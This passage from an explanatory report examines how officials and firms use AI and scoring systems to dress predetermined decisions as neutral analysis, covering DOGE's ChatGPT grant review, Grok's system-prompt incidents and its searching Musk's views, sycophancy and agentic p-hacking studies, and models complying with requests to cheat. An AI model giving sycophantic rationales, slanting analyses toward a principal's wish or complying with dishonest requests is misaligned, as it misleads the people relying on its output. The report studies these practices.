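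It is less clear how often ChatGPT's answer was "Yes". McMahon counts 1,057 terminated grants labeled DEI, but that total may include grants staff had flagged, so dividing it by 1,162 would not give a reliable rate. The strange examples don't give one either, because the lawyers and the judge picked them for being strange. They are better evidence that nobody checked the output. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", yet neither he nor the government could name one grant he had kept because he disagreed with the model's reason.

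### What happened to the grants without a DEI label

On 1 April, McDonald asked Fox to keep any grant whose "DEI Rationale" made clear that the project had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, even though this was a modest request that used DOGE's own spreadsheet as the test.

DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel, of which 1,057 had a DEI label. The several hundred without one also lost their money, and there were enough of them for McMahon to certify a separate subclass of plaintiffs. A "No" usually led to cancellation, as a "Yes" did. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear that they wanted to cancel any grant that "didn't fit the priorities of the new administration", whether or not it involved DEI.

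ChatGPT's answers therefore affected the outcome much less than a reader of the spreadsheets would think. But they gave Fox a separate written reason for each flagged grant, which made a mass cancellation look like a review of individual projects. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons he received. When lawyers showed him examples at his deposition, he agreed that several made no sense. One was that a plan to digitise antique medical books with movable flaps would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

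The case only partly fits the definition of objectivity-laundering. The conclusion was predetermined, and ChatGPT supplied reasons for it that looked like analysis. But DOGE never told the public that a neutral AI system had chosen which grants to cancel. The notices to grantees did not mention ChatGPT, and the government's lawyers later raised its use as a defence.

To explain the bad reasons, McMahon wrote that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted grounds for termination, and had supplied them to please its user. Research on sycophancy shows that models can behave this way, but nobody tested whether this one did. The literal meaning of "relate at all" could explain many of the "Yes" answers without sycophancy, and the "No" answers are evidence that the model wasn't simply saying what Fox wanted to hear. An instruction-change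 test could help separate the two explanations by resubmitting the same descriptions, first with a neutral question and a definition of DEI, and then with a prompt that hinted at a wish to keep the grants. The judge's decision did not depend on which explanation was correct.

### From 27 documents to about 3,700

None of this was known when the plaintiffs sued in May 2025. They soon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protected the grant money while the case continued. McMahon thought then that they would probably succeed on their free speech claim. She did not think they had shown that DOGE had acted without legal authority, because the evidence included little about DOGE's role and nothing about ChatGPT. A year later she ruled for them on the legal authority claim too.

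The government first produced 27 documents, all from the NEH, as the full record of its decision. They did not show who had selected the grants, how they had done it, or that software had been involved. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete, ordered the government to complete it, and allowed the plaintiffs to seek more evidence through discovery. About 3,700 more documents followed, and in late January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath. McDonald was still learning things about his own agency's cancellations at that point. The judge concluded that the government had misrepresented the first record as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith.

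The spreadsheets were the best evidence of timing and method. They preserved the keyword list, the "Craziest Grants" category, the prompt and the answers as Fox had used them. But a spreadsheet can't show what its author was trying to do, since somebody might also ask ChatGPT about DEI to clear grants that staff had doubts about.

Fox testified that he used the model "to highlight why [a] grant may relate to DEI", which is a request for arguments on only one side. He also said that he was looking for grants to put on "the road to termination". On 31 March, Fox had told McDonald that he was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh admitted under oath that no such pressure had come from the White House and called the message a "time pressure tactic".

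The emails and the testimony conflicted on who made the decisions. The government relied on McDonald's testimony that he "was the final decider", because the law gives the NEH's chair authority over grants. But McDonald had told Fox in his 1 April email that "it's your decision", and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had "both rejected" McDonald's recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside the agency. An NEH official told one grantee that "DOGE did indeed cancel your award", and that NEH staff had not realised it was happening.

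McMahon believed the emails, which predated the lawsuit and so weren't written to help either side win it. She called McDonald's name on the letters a "fig leaf". She seems right about the cancellations, though McDonald may have had a little more influence than she suggests. Even ACLS, which had a strong reason to play down his role, says he and Wolfson compiled a spreadsheet recommending which grants to keep.

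All three men had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages are permanently lost. The plaintiffs asked the judge to penalise the government for the loss, but she refused because they had already won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of court.

### When can a court look behind the stated reason?

The Administrative Procedure Act is the main US statute for challenging federal agencies' decisions in court. A judge hearing such a challenge usually reads the agency's record and decides whether the reasons in it are good enough, without investigating why officials made the decision. This works only if agencies record their reasons honestly, and the courts have developed three rules to make them do so.

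The whole-record rule requires an agency to hand over everything its decision-makers considered, "directly or indirectly", not just the documents that make the decision look good. The NEH broke this rule by submitting 27 documents that left out the work of the people who had chosen the grants to cancel.

The rule against post hoc (after-the-fact) justification holds an agency to the reasons it gave when it acted, so its lawyers may not defend the decision later with better ones. Otherwise an agency could decide first, wait for a lawsuit, and then commission whatever analysis the case required. The rule fits AI-written reasons poorly, because an official with a language model can produce a thousand reasons in advance almost as easily as one afterwards. Fox's rationales existed before the termination letters went out, so they were not post hoc in the legal sense. But he had sought them to justify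 terminations, which is the kind of reasoning the rule is meant to discourage.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) deals with this problem more directly. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court held that the stated reason appeared to be contrived and sent the matter back to the agency. It said that agencies must give "genuine justifications" because judicial review of an invented reason would be meaningless.

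The census case is close to objectivity-laundering without a computer, with the Justice Department's request serving as the neutral analysis. But the ruling doesn't help challengers in every case of mixed motives. The Court accepted that officials act on policy preferences they bring to office, and that a decision is not invalid merely because they also had unstated reasons. A challenger has to show a serious mismatch between the explanation and what happened. That usually requires internal documents, which courts seldom order officials to produce without some sign that the official record is incomplete or that officials acted in bad faith.

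### The government's case

The government mainly argued that it had hidden nothing. The president had campaigned against DEI, won, and signed public orders telling agencies to stop funding it, and the agencies' job was to carry out those orders. In one filing, the government's lawyers accepted that officials had picked grants to cancel for their perceived link to DEI, and cited the executive order as the reason. DOGE announced on X in May 2025 that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

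This argument has force, since using a machine to apply an openly stated policy is not laundering. The government also relied on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning while refusing to fund abortion as part of it. If officials may choose what to fund, they may presumably change those choices after an election.

McMahon agreed that a new administration may set new priorities for future grants. But in *Rust*, Congress had written the limit into the statute. In the law that created the NEH, Congress instead told the agency to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. DOGE was treating that focus as disqualifying.

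The policy was also less open than the government claimed. In one version of the termination letter, the government told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that they had materially failed to comply with the grant's terms. Nobody had determined whether any particular recipient had complied. The letter did not mention DEI, and a scholar who received it could not have learned from it that a chatbot had flagged one line of the project description.

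In court, the government added that it had terminated the grants to reward merit, end preferential treatment and cut waste. It argued for rational basis review, the most lenient constitutional test, under which judges normally accept any plausible and legitimate purpose, even one that lawyers think of later. McMahon held that a stricter test applied and that the terminations would fail the lenient one too. Nobody at DOGE had read an application or compared one grant's merit with another's.

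Finally, the government suggested that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's line, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the government was responsible for the classifications. This point probably applies more widely beyond the NEH than any other in the ruling, because it would hold equally for an agency that used a much better prompt.

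### What the court decided, and what it left open

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds:

- **Free speech.** The terminations violated the First Amendment, because DOGE had penalised grantees for viewpoints it associated with DEI and for their perceived association with the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection.** They violated the equal protection guarantee in the Fifth Amendment, because DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants.
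- **Lack of authority.** Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants, so its decisions had no legal effect.

She declared the cancellations void and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. She did not order immediate payment of the grants.

The judge decided the case under the Constitution and the NEH's statute. She did not decide whether the terminations were "arbitrary and capricious", the usual claim under the Administrative Procedure Act that an agency failed to reason properly. The complaints about an undefined term, a 120-character limit and unread applications fit best under that claim. But in 2025 the Supreme Court had issued two emergency orders suggesting that such claims over cancelled grants may belong in a different court, and the plaintiffs could get the same remedy without one. The case is therefore not a precedent that a one-line ChatGPT prompt is an unlawful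 way to review grants. The rules on honest records helped to bring out the evidence, but the judge did not set the terminations aside on the ground that the stated reasons were a pretext.

The free-speech ruling was based on DOGE cancelling grants because it believed they expressed a disfavoured view, whether or not that belief was correct. The result would have been the same if ChatGPT had identified DEI grants with perfect accuracy.

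The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit is now considering the equal protection question, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, an undated page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. The group points out that DOGE ran no matching searches for "white" or "heterosexual".

Judges in other cases disagree about the free-speech question. The Ninth Circuit has indicated that ending grants over DEI was probably an attempt to suppress a viewpoint. In a dispute over an Illinois nonprofit's education grants, judges on the Seventh Circuit doubted whether such cuts are viewpoint discrimination, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*. The ruling on DOGE's authority depends on a separate question, who made the decisions, and most of the evidence for that came out only after the judge rejected the first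 27 documents.

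## How can a language model be led to give reasons for a chosen answer?

Language models can respond to a wish that nobody states, whether or not ChatGPT did so for the DOGE officials. A principal can therefore get reasons for the answer it wants without asking for them. It can ask a leading question, choose which documents the model sees, write the wish into a system prompt, restrict the permitted answers, or run the model many times and keep the result it prefers.

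### Leading questions

The director of the nurse programme might ask a model, "What are the main reasons this programme isn't delivering value?" The question assumes the programme isn't delivering value, and a model that simply does as asked will list reasons. Wording can also affect a model's verdict when the question leaves both answers open. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Hwang and colleagues had 14 models judge the same content with the question worded positively or negatively. Some models gave inconsistent verdicts as much as 66% of the time.

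A hint at the preferred answer is often enough, because models tend to agree with users, a behaviour called sycophancy. Developers train assistants partly on human preferences. People compare two answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct, training rewards agreement. Sharma and colleagues studied five assistants and traced part of their sycophancy to such preference data. More capable models are not necessarily less sycophantic. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), early work by Perez and colleagues found that larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often.

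The hint doesn't have to say which answer the user prefers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models changed 46% of their classifications when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. A principal can exploit this by asking the question only after unwelcome answers. If half of a model's yes-or-no answers are unwelcome at first, challenging each of those once at that flip rate leaves about 27% of all answers unwelcome.

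Researchers measure sycophancy in different ways, so there is no single rate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes one benchmark that measures how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one when the user pushes back. Another measures how often a model mirrors the user's opinions on subjects such as politics. Newer models seem to be improving. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, although excessively discouraging or moralising replies had increased slightly. The new model also remarked more often that it might be in a test. This is a reason for some caution about good test scores, although Anthropic had seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

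A September 2026 experiment by Balani and Panda comes closest to the nurse case. They had a model report on summaries of statistical results and varied the instructions. In addition to a neutral version, they asked the model to be completely honest, to be "as brutally critical as possible", or to search for any sign of significance. They never told it to state anything false. They ran each combination of summary and instruction 30 times, and a second model judged whether each report's main claim about the data was wrong. The table gives the share of reports judged wrong.

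| Results in the summary | Neutral | Honest | Brutally critical | Seeking significance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large enough study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, in a study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

The 97% should worry anyone whose programme is under review, because an agency that wanted to close an effective programme could ask for a brutally critical review and almost always get the evidence dismissed. The model cast doubt on a real result rather than inventing a null one, citing things like the sample size and how uniform the effects were.

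The 100% is more surprising, because these errors did not give the user what the prompt asked for. Most of the reports refused to claim an effect but called the null result clean or credible, though the study was too small to support that either. Balani and Panda attribute nearly all the factual errors to these two cells, but by their own figures about a third occurred elsewhere, mostly where the critical prompt was paired with the small study.

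The second row shows that pressure doesn't always work. The summary marked those results as failing a robustness check, which probably left little room for interpretation. The experiment used one unnamed model, so the percentages may not apply to other models.

### Selected documents

Leaving the programme's good years out of the file can lead even a model with no sycophancy to give reasons for a chosen answer. So can giving it a staff-written summary instead of the records. The model's reasons can be accurate, relevant and well argued, and a reader who checks them all against the file will find no mistake.

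When a model can search the web, it collects some of the documents itself, and its search terms determine which ones it finds. A search for "failures of home visiting programmes" will find documents about failures. The user may never see the search terms the model used.

### System prompts and the Grok incidents

The agency could state its preference in the system prompt, for instance by telling the model that assessments should support the agency's plan to consolidate services. Staff could then type neutral questions, get slanted answers, and truthfully say that they had asked neutrally.

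On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy.

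xAI said the change had circumvented its review process and promised checks to stop employees from doing this again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, IT-Online reported. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February.

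If xAI's account is right, somebody deliberately gave Grok a conclusion without the company's approval. The account does not establish that Musk ordered the change. People noticed it within hours because it also affected answers to questions that weren't about South Africa. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

In early July, users complained that Grok's answers had moved to the right. One said Grok had told them that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that the shift came from a change xAI had made to the system prompt. Musk had earlier criticised Grok for "parroting legacy media". This time the company itself had changed the instructions, but changing Grok's general editorial line is different from deciding what it should say on each question.

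Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering users who asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. The programmer Simon Willison recorded it doing this with a question about the conflict in the Middle East. According to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, its visible reasoning included the line "Currently looking at his views to see if they guide the answer."

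The Decoder reported that Grok 4 had no official instruction to follow Musk, and Willison (2025) thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended. In an explanation Willison quoted on 15 July, xAI said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI. According to xAI, the model also reasoned that it was made by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company".

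This explanation comes from the company with the most to lose, but it fits the reasoning that users could see. If it is right, the July behaviour was harder to test for than the May incident. In May the principal's wish *g* was in the prompt, and deleting it restored the old behaviour. In July Grok found the wish on the internet, so a tester would have had to block the search or remove the maker's name.

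xAI's first remedy was to add an instruction. The Decoder quotes the new prompt as requiring answers from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The company also said that a fix to the underlying model was in the works, which suggests that it didn't think the prompt was the whole problem.

The July searches were probably not objectivity-laundering, because there is no good evidence that anyone at xAI had decided what Grok should conclude. The effect on readers was similar, though, since someone who asked a supposedly "truth-seeking" system about Gaza could get an answer based on its owner's posts. The case for calling it laundering would be much stronger if xAI had learned of the searches and let them continue while still advertising Grok's independence.

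### A short menu of answers

A principal can also control the form of the answer, as Fox did by making ChatGPT begin with "Yes" or "No". The director might ask whether the agency should close the nurse programme now or phase it out over a year. Even if the model weighs the evidence carefully and honestly, the programme closes whichever option it picks.

The harm is harder to notice when a menu of answers leaves out "the evidence can't tell us". In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI systems declare each hypothesis "supported" or "not supported", with inconclusive evidence counted as "not supported". That is reasonable in an experiment whose readers know the rule. But an agency could apply the same rule to a small, inconclusive study of the nurse programme and announce that an AI analysis did not support the claim that home visits help.

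### Running the analysis until it agrees

In the invented results for the nurse programme, the model recommended closure in 3 of 20 runs, even with a neutral prompt and strong records. If each run has a 15% chance of recommending closure, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such recommendation in *n* runs is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 80% for ten runs and 96% for twenty. The director can therefore get a recommendation to close without slanting the prompt, by running it repeatedly and deleting the other answers.

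Statisticians call the human version of this *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. AI agents, which are models that can write and run code over many steps, make it much easier. Bertran and colleagues used four models to run almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets. One task was to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In some prompts, the researchers described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, while in others they told the agent to look for support for it or openly encouraged p-hacking.

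The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the strongest encouragement than with the sceptical prompt, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible made only a modest difference. An AI auditor that read the full transcripts rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of the neutral ones. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap between the prompts but didn't close it.

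Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that a stated belief alone can lead a model to give reasons for a chosen answer. One of their questions was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short paragraph expressing a pro- or anti-immigration belief in its system prompt and told all of them to analyse the same survey data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report.

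Agents with pro-immigration prompts tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with anti-immigration prompts tended to report that immigration lowers it. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views on the same question. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. They found similar splits on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

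The two studies' results seem to conflict on how much a belief matters, possibly because the studies involved different amounts of searching. In the first round of the experiment by Miao and colleagues, opposing agents got nearly identical results. The gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they picked one analysis to report. For example, when both sides saw a similar negative estimate, the anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and planned further adjustments. Either reaction is defensible, so this kind of bias is hard to see in a finished report.

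An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the final analyses. Human experts checked 40 of them and, by majority, passed 31. They read a summary of the chosen analysis, with about as much detail as a published article would give, and nothing about the other 99 analyses. The experts often disagreed with one another, so a pass was not strong evidence of quality.

Models refuse some crude requests. Balani and Panda recount that Asher and colleagues asked two coding agents to search for significant results in studies that had found little or nothing. The agents refused, saying this would be scientific misconduct. When the researchers described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents carried it out.

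Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a published result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. They call it the *m-value*. Let *T* be the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that passed review, and let *t* be the published result. Then

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}.

If researchers reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% of the human teams' analyses of the immigration question had one that low. Building the comparison set with AI agents cost about $100.

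A low m-value is a reason to ask how the researchers chose their analysis, but they may have chosen an unusual one because it was better. A high m-value doesn't show that they chose it impartially. In the immigration data, 71% of the acceptable analyses pointed to a negative effect, so a principal who wanted a negative result could have published a typical analysis.

### LLM hacking

Selection can also happen before the statistical analysis. Researchers often use large language models (LLMs) to label thousands of texts, for example by marking each sentence of a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing, and then test whether the labels differ between parties. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied how much the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion. They call it "LLM hacking" when such choices lead to a wrong conclusion,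 whether intentionally or not.

They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. For each of 2,361 hypotheses they ran the same regression twice, once with human labels and once with a model's, and checked whether both gave the same answer about a difference between groups. They counted three kinds of wrong conclusion:

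- a false positive, where only the model's labels showed a significant difference
- a missed effect, where only the human labels did
- a reversed effect, where both did but in opposite directions

The overall risk is half the sum of the rates of false positives, missed effects and reversed effects, because false positives can occur only when there is no real difference and the other two errors only when there is one. For GPT-4o, the best model, these rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3% respectively, for a risk of about 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%. Accurate labelling helped but did not ensure correct conclusions, because errors that fall unevenly between two groups can create or hide a difference. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure but still gave wrong conclusions half the time.

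Those rates describe honest researchers who pick one reasonable setup. Someone with a predetermined conclusion needs only one setup that gives the desired result. By choosing among setups, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, hide 98.1% of real effects, and reverse 68.3% of them.

These figures include very small models that a careful reviewer might question. Using only the seven best models, the researchers could still produce a false positive in 69.7% of cases and hide a real effect in 68.1%. All of these models are now old, and better ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but a principal who is looking for a mistake can still use an old model.

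Human labels protected best against accidental errors. With 100 human labels and no model, false positives fell to around 10%, and with 1,000 the overall risk was about 20%. Statistical corrections that combine human and machine labels also controlled false positives, but their rate of missed real effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than with an uncorrected mixture. Writing better prompts made little difference.

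None of this stops a principal who wants the wrong answer. To guard against that, Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance, report every combination they tried, and release the labels. Advance registration is the most useful of these, since a complete report of the combinations tried depends on the researcher's honesty.

### Vague goals and deniable requests

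All these methods let a principal avoid saying "give me this answer", and people seem to behave worse when they have that option. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a study in *Nature*, paid participants to report ten die rolls, with one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others handed the reporting to a simple program. The first experiment had 597 participants and the second, in which they could choose whether to delegate, had 801. The results were very similar:

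| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Gave the program a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat by rule, a participant had to write something like "if the roll is a two, report a six", whereas with the dial they only had to express a preference for profit. The 15% should be interpreted cautiously because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of these categories.

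The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language, which is closer to prompting a chatbot. About a quarter asked for some cheating, much the same as with explicit rules and far fewer than with the dial. In the die-roll task, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. So the temptation seems to come from how people control the agent rather than from the agent being a machine. Ordinary language can still be as vague as a dial. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

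The models complied with requests to cheat more often than people did. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated 98% of the time in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. In a second task, about under-reporting income for tax, the four models complied with roughly 60% of such requests. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% across the two tasks, even though they lost money by refusing. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

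Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. Given general reminders about honesty, the three newer models still mostly complied with requests to cheat in the die-roll task. The most effective warning was a flat prohibition on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the principal's own instructions. A principal with a predetermined conclusion has no reason to add that line, and a developer would have to write a different one for every task somebody might want to cheat at.

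## What can a forensic audit of a scoring system establish?

Scoring systems are easier to audit than language models, because the same version always gives the same score for the same facts. A forensic audit uses this to work out afterwards how a system reached its results and what its owner changed. An auditor with little access sees only the outcomes. With more access, the auditor can compare outcomes with the facts that went in, run the program, or read the history of changes to it and the memos behind them.

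To illustrate the methods, suppose the health agency scores families who apply for nurse visits and approves those with 10 points or more. The director wants to pay for fewer visits.

### Outcomes only

An auditor who has only the final scores can check whether they bunch on one side of the threshold. Suppose a family needs 10 points to get a nurse, and 60 families scored 8, 93 scored 9, 20 scored 10 and 52 scored 11. A straight line between the counts at 8 and 11 points predicts about 57 families with 9 points and 55 with 10. So about 35 families seem to have lost the point they needed.

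Scores also bunch for innocent reasons. If most answers are worth 3 points, many families will total 9 wherever the threshold is. The auditor can check this against a year when the agency used a different threshold. If the agency required 8 points that year and the surplus was at 7, somebody was responding to the threshold. Families have no reason to lower their own scores, so suspicion falls on the staff who enter the answers. The auditor can't tell from the scores whether the director told staff to lower them.

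Bunching reveals interference with individual cases, but it may not appear if the director instead raises the threshold or cuts the points for a factor.

Some agencies also record the tool's advice and the staff's decision in each case, which allows a second check. Suppose the tool advised approving visits for 600 families, and staff refused 150 of them. It advised refusing another 400, and staff approved 8. Because the groups differ in size, the auditor compares the override rates, which are 25% for advice to approve and 2% for advice to refuse.

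Such a gap shows which way staff lean, but not why. The director may have pressed them to refuse, the tool may be too generous, or staff may have to write a justification only when they approve a family against its advice. If staff had noticed something the tool missed, follow-up should show that the 150 families they refused needed less help than the 450 they approved, after allowing for the 150 having gone without it. ICE officers' overrides were even more lopsided, but the agency released no follow-up data that could have justified them.

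### Inputs and outputs: Allstate's prices

An auditor who can match each output with the facts behind it can often reconstruct a rule without seeing the program. The Markup (2020), a news outlet that investigates technology, did this with Consumer Reports for a car insurance plan. Most US states forbid insurers to charge different prices to customers who pose the same risk. In 2013 Allstate, a large insurer, asked Maryland to approve a plan for moving customers from prices based on an old risk model to prices based on a new one. When regulators asked questions, the company submitted thousands of pages. According to The Markup's main story, these included the plan's effect on every customer.

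The data gave three six-month prices for each of 92,792 policies: the current price, the price under the new risk model, and the price Allstate proposed to charge in the meantime. The proposed price depended partly on "retention models", which estimated how likely a customer was to stay after a price change. The resulting table of adjustments was 1,101 pages long.

The journalists first fitted a simple equation that predicted the proposed price from the other two, and looked for customers whose price it predicted badly. They found a separate group of 1,831 policies facing increases of 9.5% to 20%. Everyone else who was due an increase would have paid at most about 5% more. They then trained a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, on 80% of the policies and tested it on the rest, where it put 99.69% into the right group.

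That figure sounds better than it is, because large increases affected only 2% of policies, and a tree that missed every one could still have scored about 98%. But the tree found 356 of the 366 large increases in the test data, with seven false alarms. Under the simple rule it found, customers faced an increase of up to 20% if they were already paying more than $1,883.97 and their price under the new risk model was at least $381 higher.

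For example, two 32-year-old men in the same county were both due an increase of about 22% under the new risk model. The one paying $814 would have paid $39 more, while the one paying $2,617 would have paid $522 more. The filing didn't include how many drivers each policy covered, so the men may have differed in some relevant way, but the same pattern held across the whole dataset.

This doesn't mean that Allstate wrote $1,883.97 into its program. The Markup found 200 policies that met both conditions but had their increases capped at about 5%, and 128 of them were within about $100 of the price cutoff. A program with a fixed cutoff would not have made those exceptions. The real formula probably used something closely related to the current price, which the filing listed among the retention models' inputs. An auditor with access to inputs and outputs can therefore learn very accurately what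 a system does and still be uncertain about its formula.

Allstate told regulators that it wanted to avoid extreme price changes that might drive customers away. This purpose fits the data badly. More than half of the customers were due a discount, typically about $150, but would typically have received $1.92, and a larger discount wouldn't have driven them away. One possible defence is that Allstate had to hold back discounts to pay for phasing in the increases. This would be true if its changes left total revenue the same in Maryland, as it said they did in Georgia. But it wouldn't explain why the customers who already paid the most faced the steepest increases.

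Allstate declined to answer detailed questions and raised no specific objection to the statistics. It called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because the plan never took effect. That is a fair limit on the audit, which shows what Allstate proposed, not what anyone paid. Maryland had rejected the plan as unfairly discriminatory. Allstate said it had withdrawn the filing itself, but a state spokesperson said it did so only after receiving the rejection. A separate dispute over Allstate's prices for loyal customers in California went to voluntary mediation, according to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022).

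The case partly matches objectivity-laundering. Allstate told regulators that it used retention models, so they knew that prices were not based on risk alone. But a regulator could hardly have seen from 1,101 pages of adjustments that the biggest spenders would get the largest increases.

### Replaying old cases through new code

With the program itself, an auditor can run cases that the owner never ran. The most useful exercise is to replay the same cases through two versions:

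1. Collect a fixed set of past cases with every fact that both versions need.
2. Run them through the old version and check that it reproduces the scores on file. If it doesn't, the auditor has the wrong version or incomplete data.
3. Run the same cases through the new version.
4. Count how many cases moved in each direction.
5. If the owner made several changes, switch them on one at a time.

Suppose the health agency raised its threshold and also changed its points, giving fewer for living far from a clinic and more for having twins. An auditor replays 1,000 applications:

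| | New version approves | New version refuses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version approved | 380 | 120 | 500 |
| Old version refused | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The approval rate falls from 50% to 40%. Published statistics might have shown the same drop, but the agency could have blamed it on a change in who applied. The replay rules that out because it uses the same applicants. It also shows that 140 families got a different answer, not just the 100 you would infer from the totals.

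Applying each change separately shows how they interact. The new threshold alone turns 30 of the 120 approvals into refusals, and the new points alone turn a different 45. The remaining 45 families lose their visits only when both changes apply, as happened to the father in the ICE example. An agency that reviewed each change only on its own would have missed these families.

A replay can't show which version is better. To judge that, the auditor needs to know what happened to the families, especially whether the 120 who lost their visits needed them less than the 380 who kept them.

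### The Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's crime laboratory, part of the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, built the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret DNA from several people mixed together, such as the traces on a gun. The laboratory used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011. For evidence *E*, the program calculated a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(*E* | the suspect contributed) / P(*E* | the suspect did not contribute)

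A ratio of 100 means that the DNA results are 100 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if they did not. The program calculated a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome and multiplied the ratios together. The laboratory then attached a verbal label, from "limited" support for ratios of 1 to 10 up to "very strong" support above 1,000.

For years the laboratory refused to show defence lawyers the source code. In a gun possession case in 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order the laboratory to hand it over, under a protective order that barred the defence from sharing it. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defence, reviewed the code. Caproni lifted the protective order in 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which then published the code. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software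 for Analyzing DNA Evidence* describes the dispute over access.

Adams had found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed. At each place in the genome, it added up the frequencies of the genetic variants in the evidence. If the total reached 97% in any of four population groups, the program ignored that place. If the evidence there pointed away from a suspect, ignoring it made the suspect look more likely to have contributed DNA.

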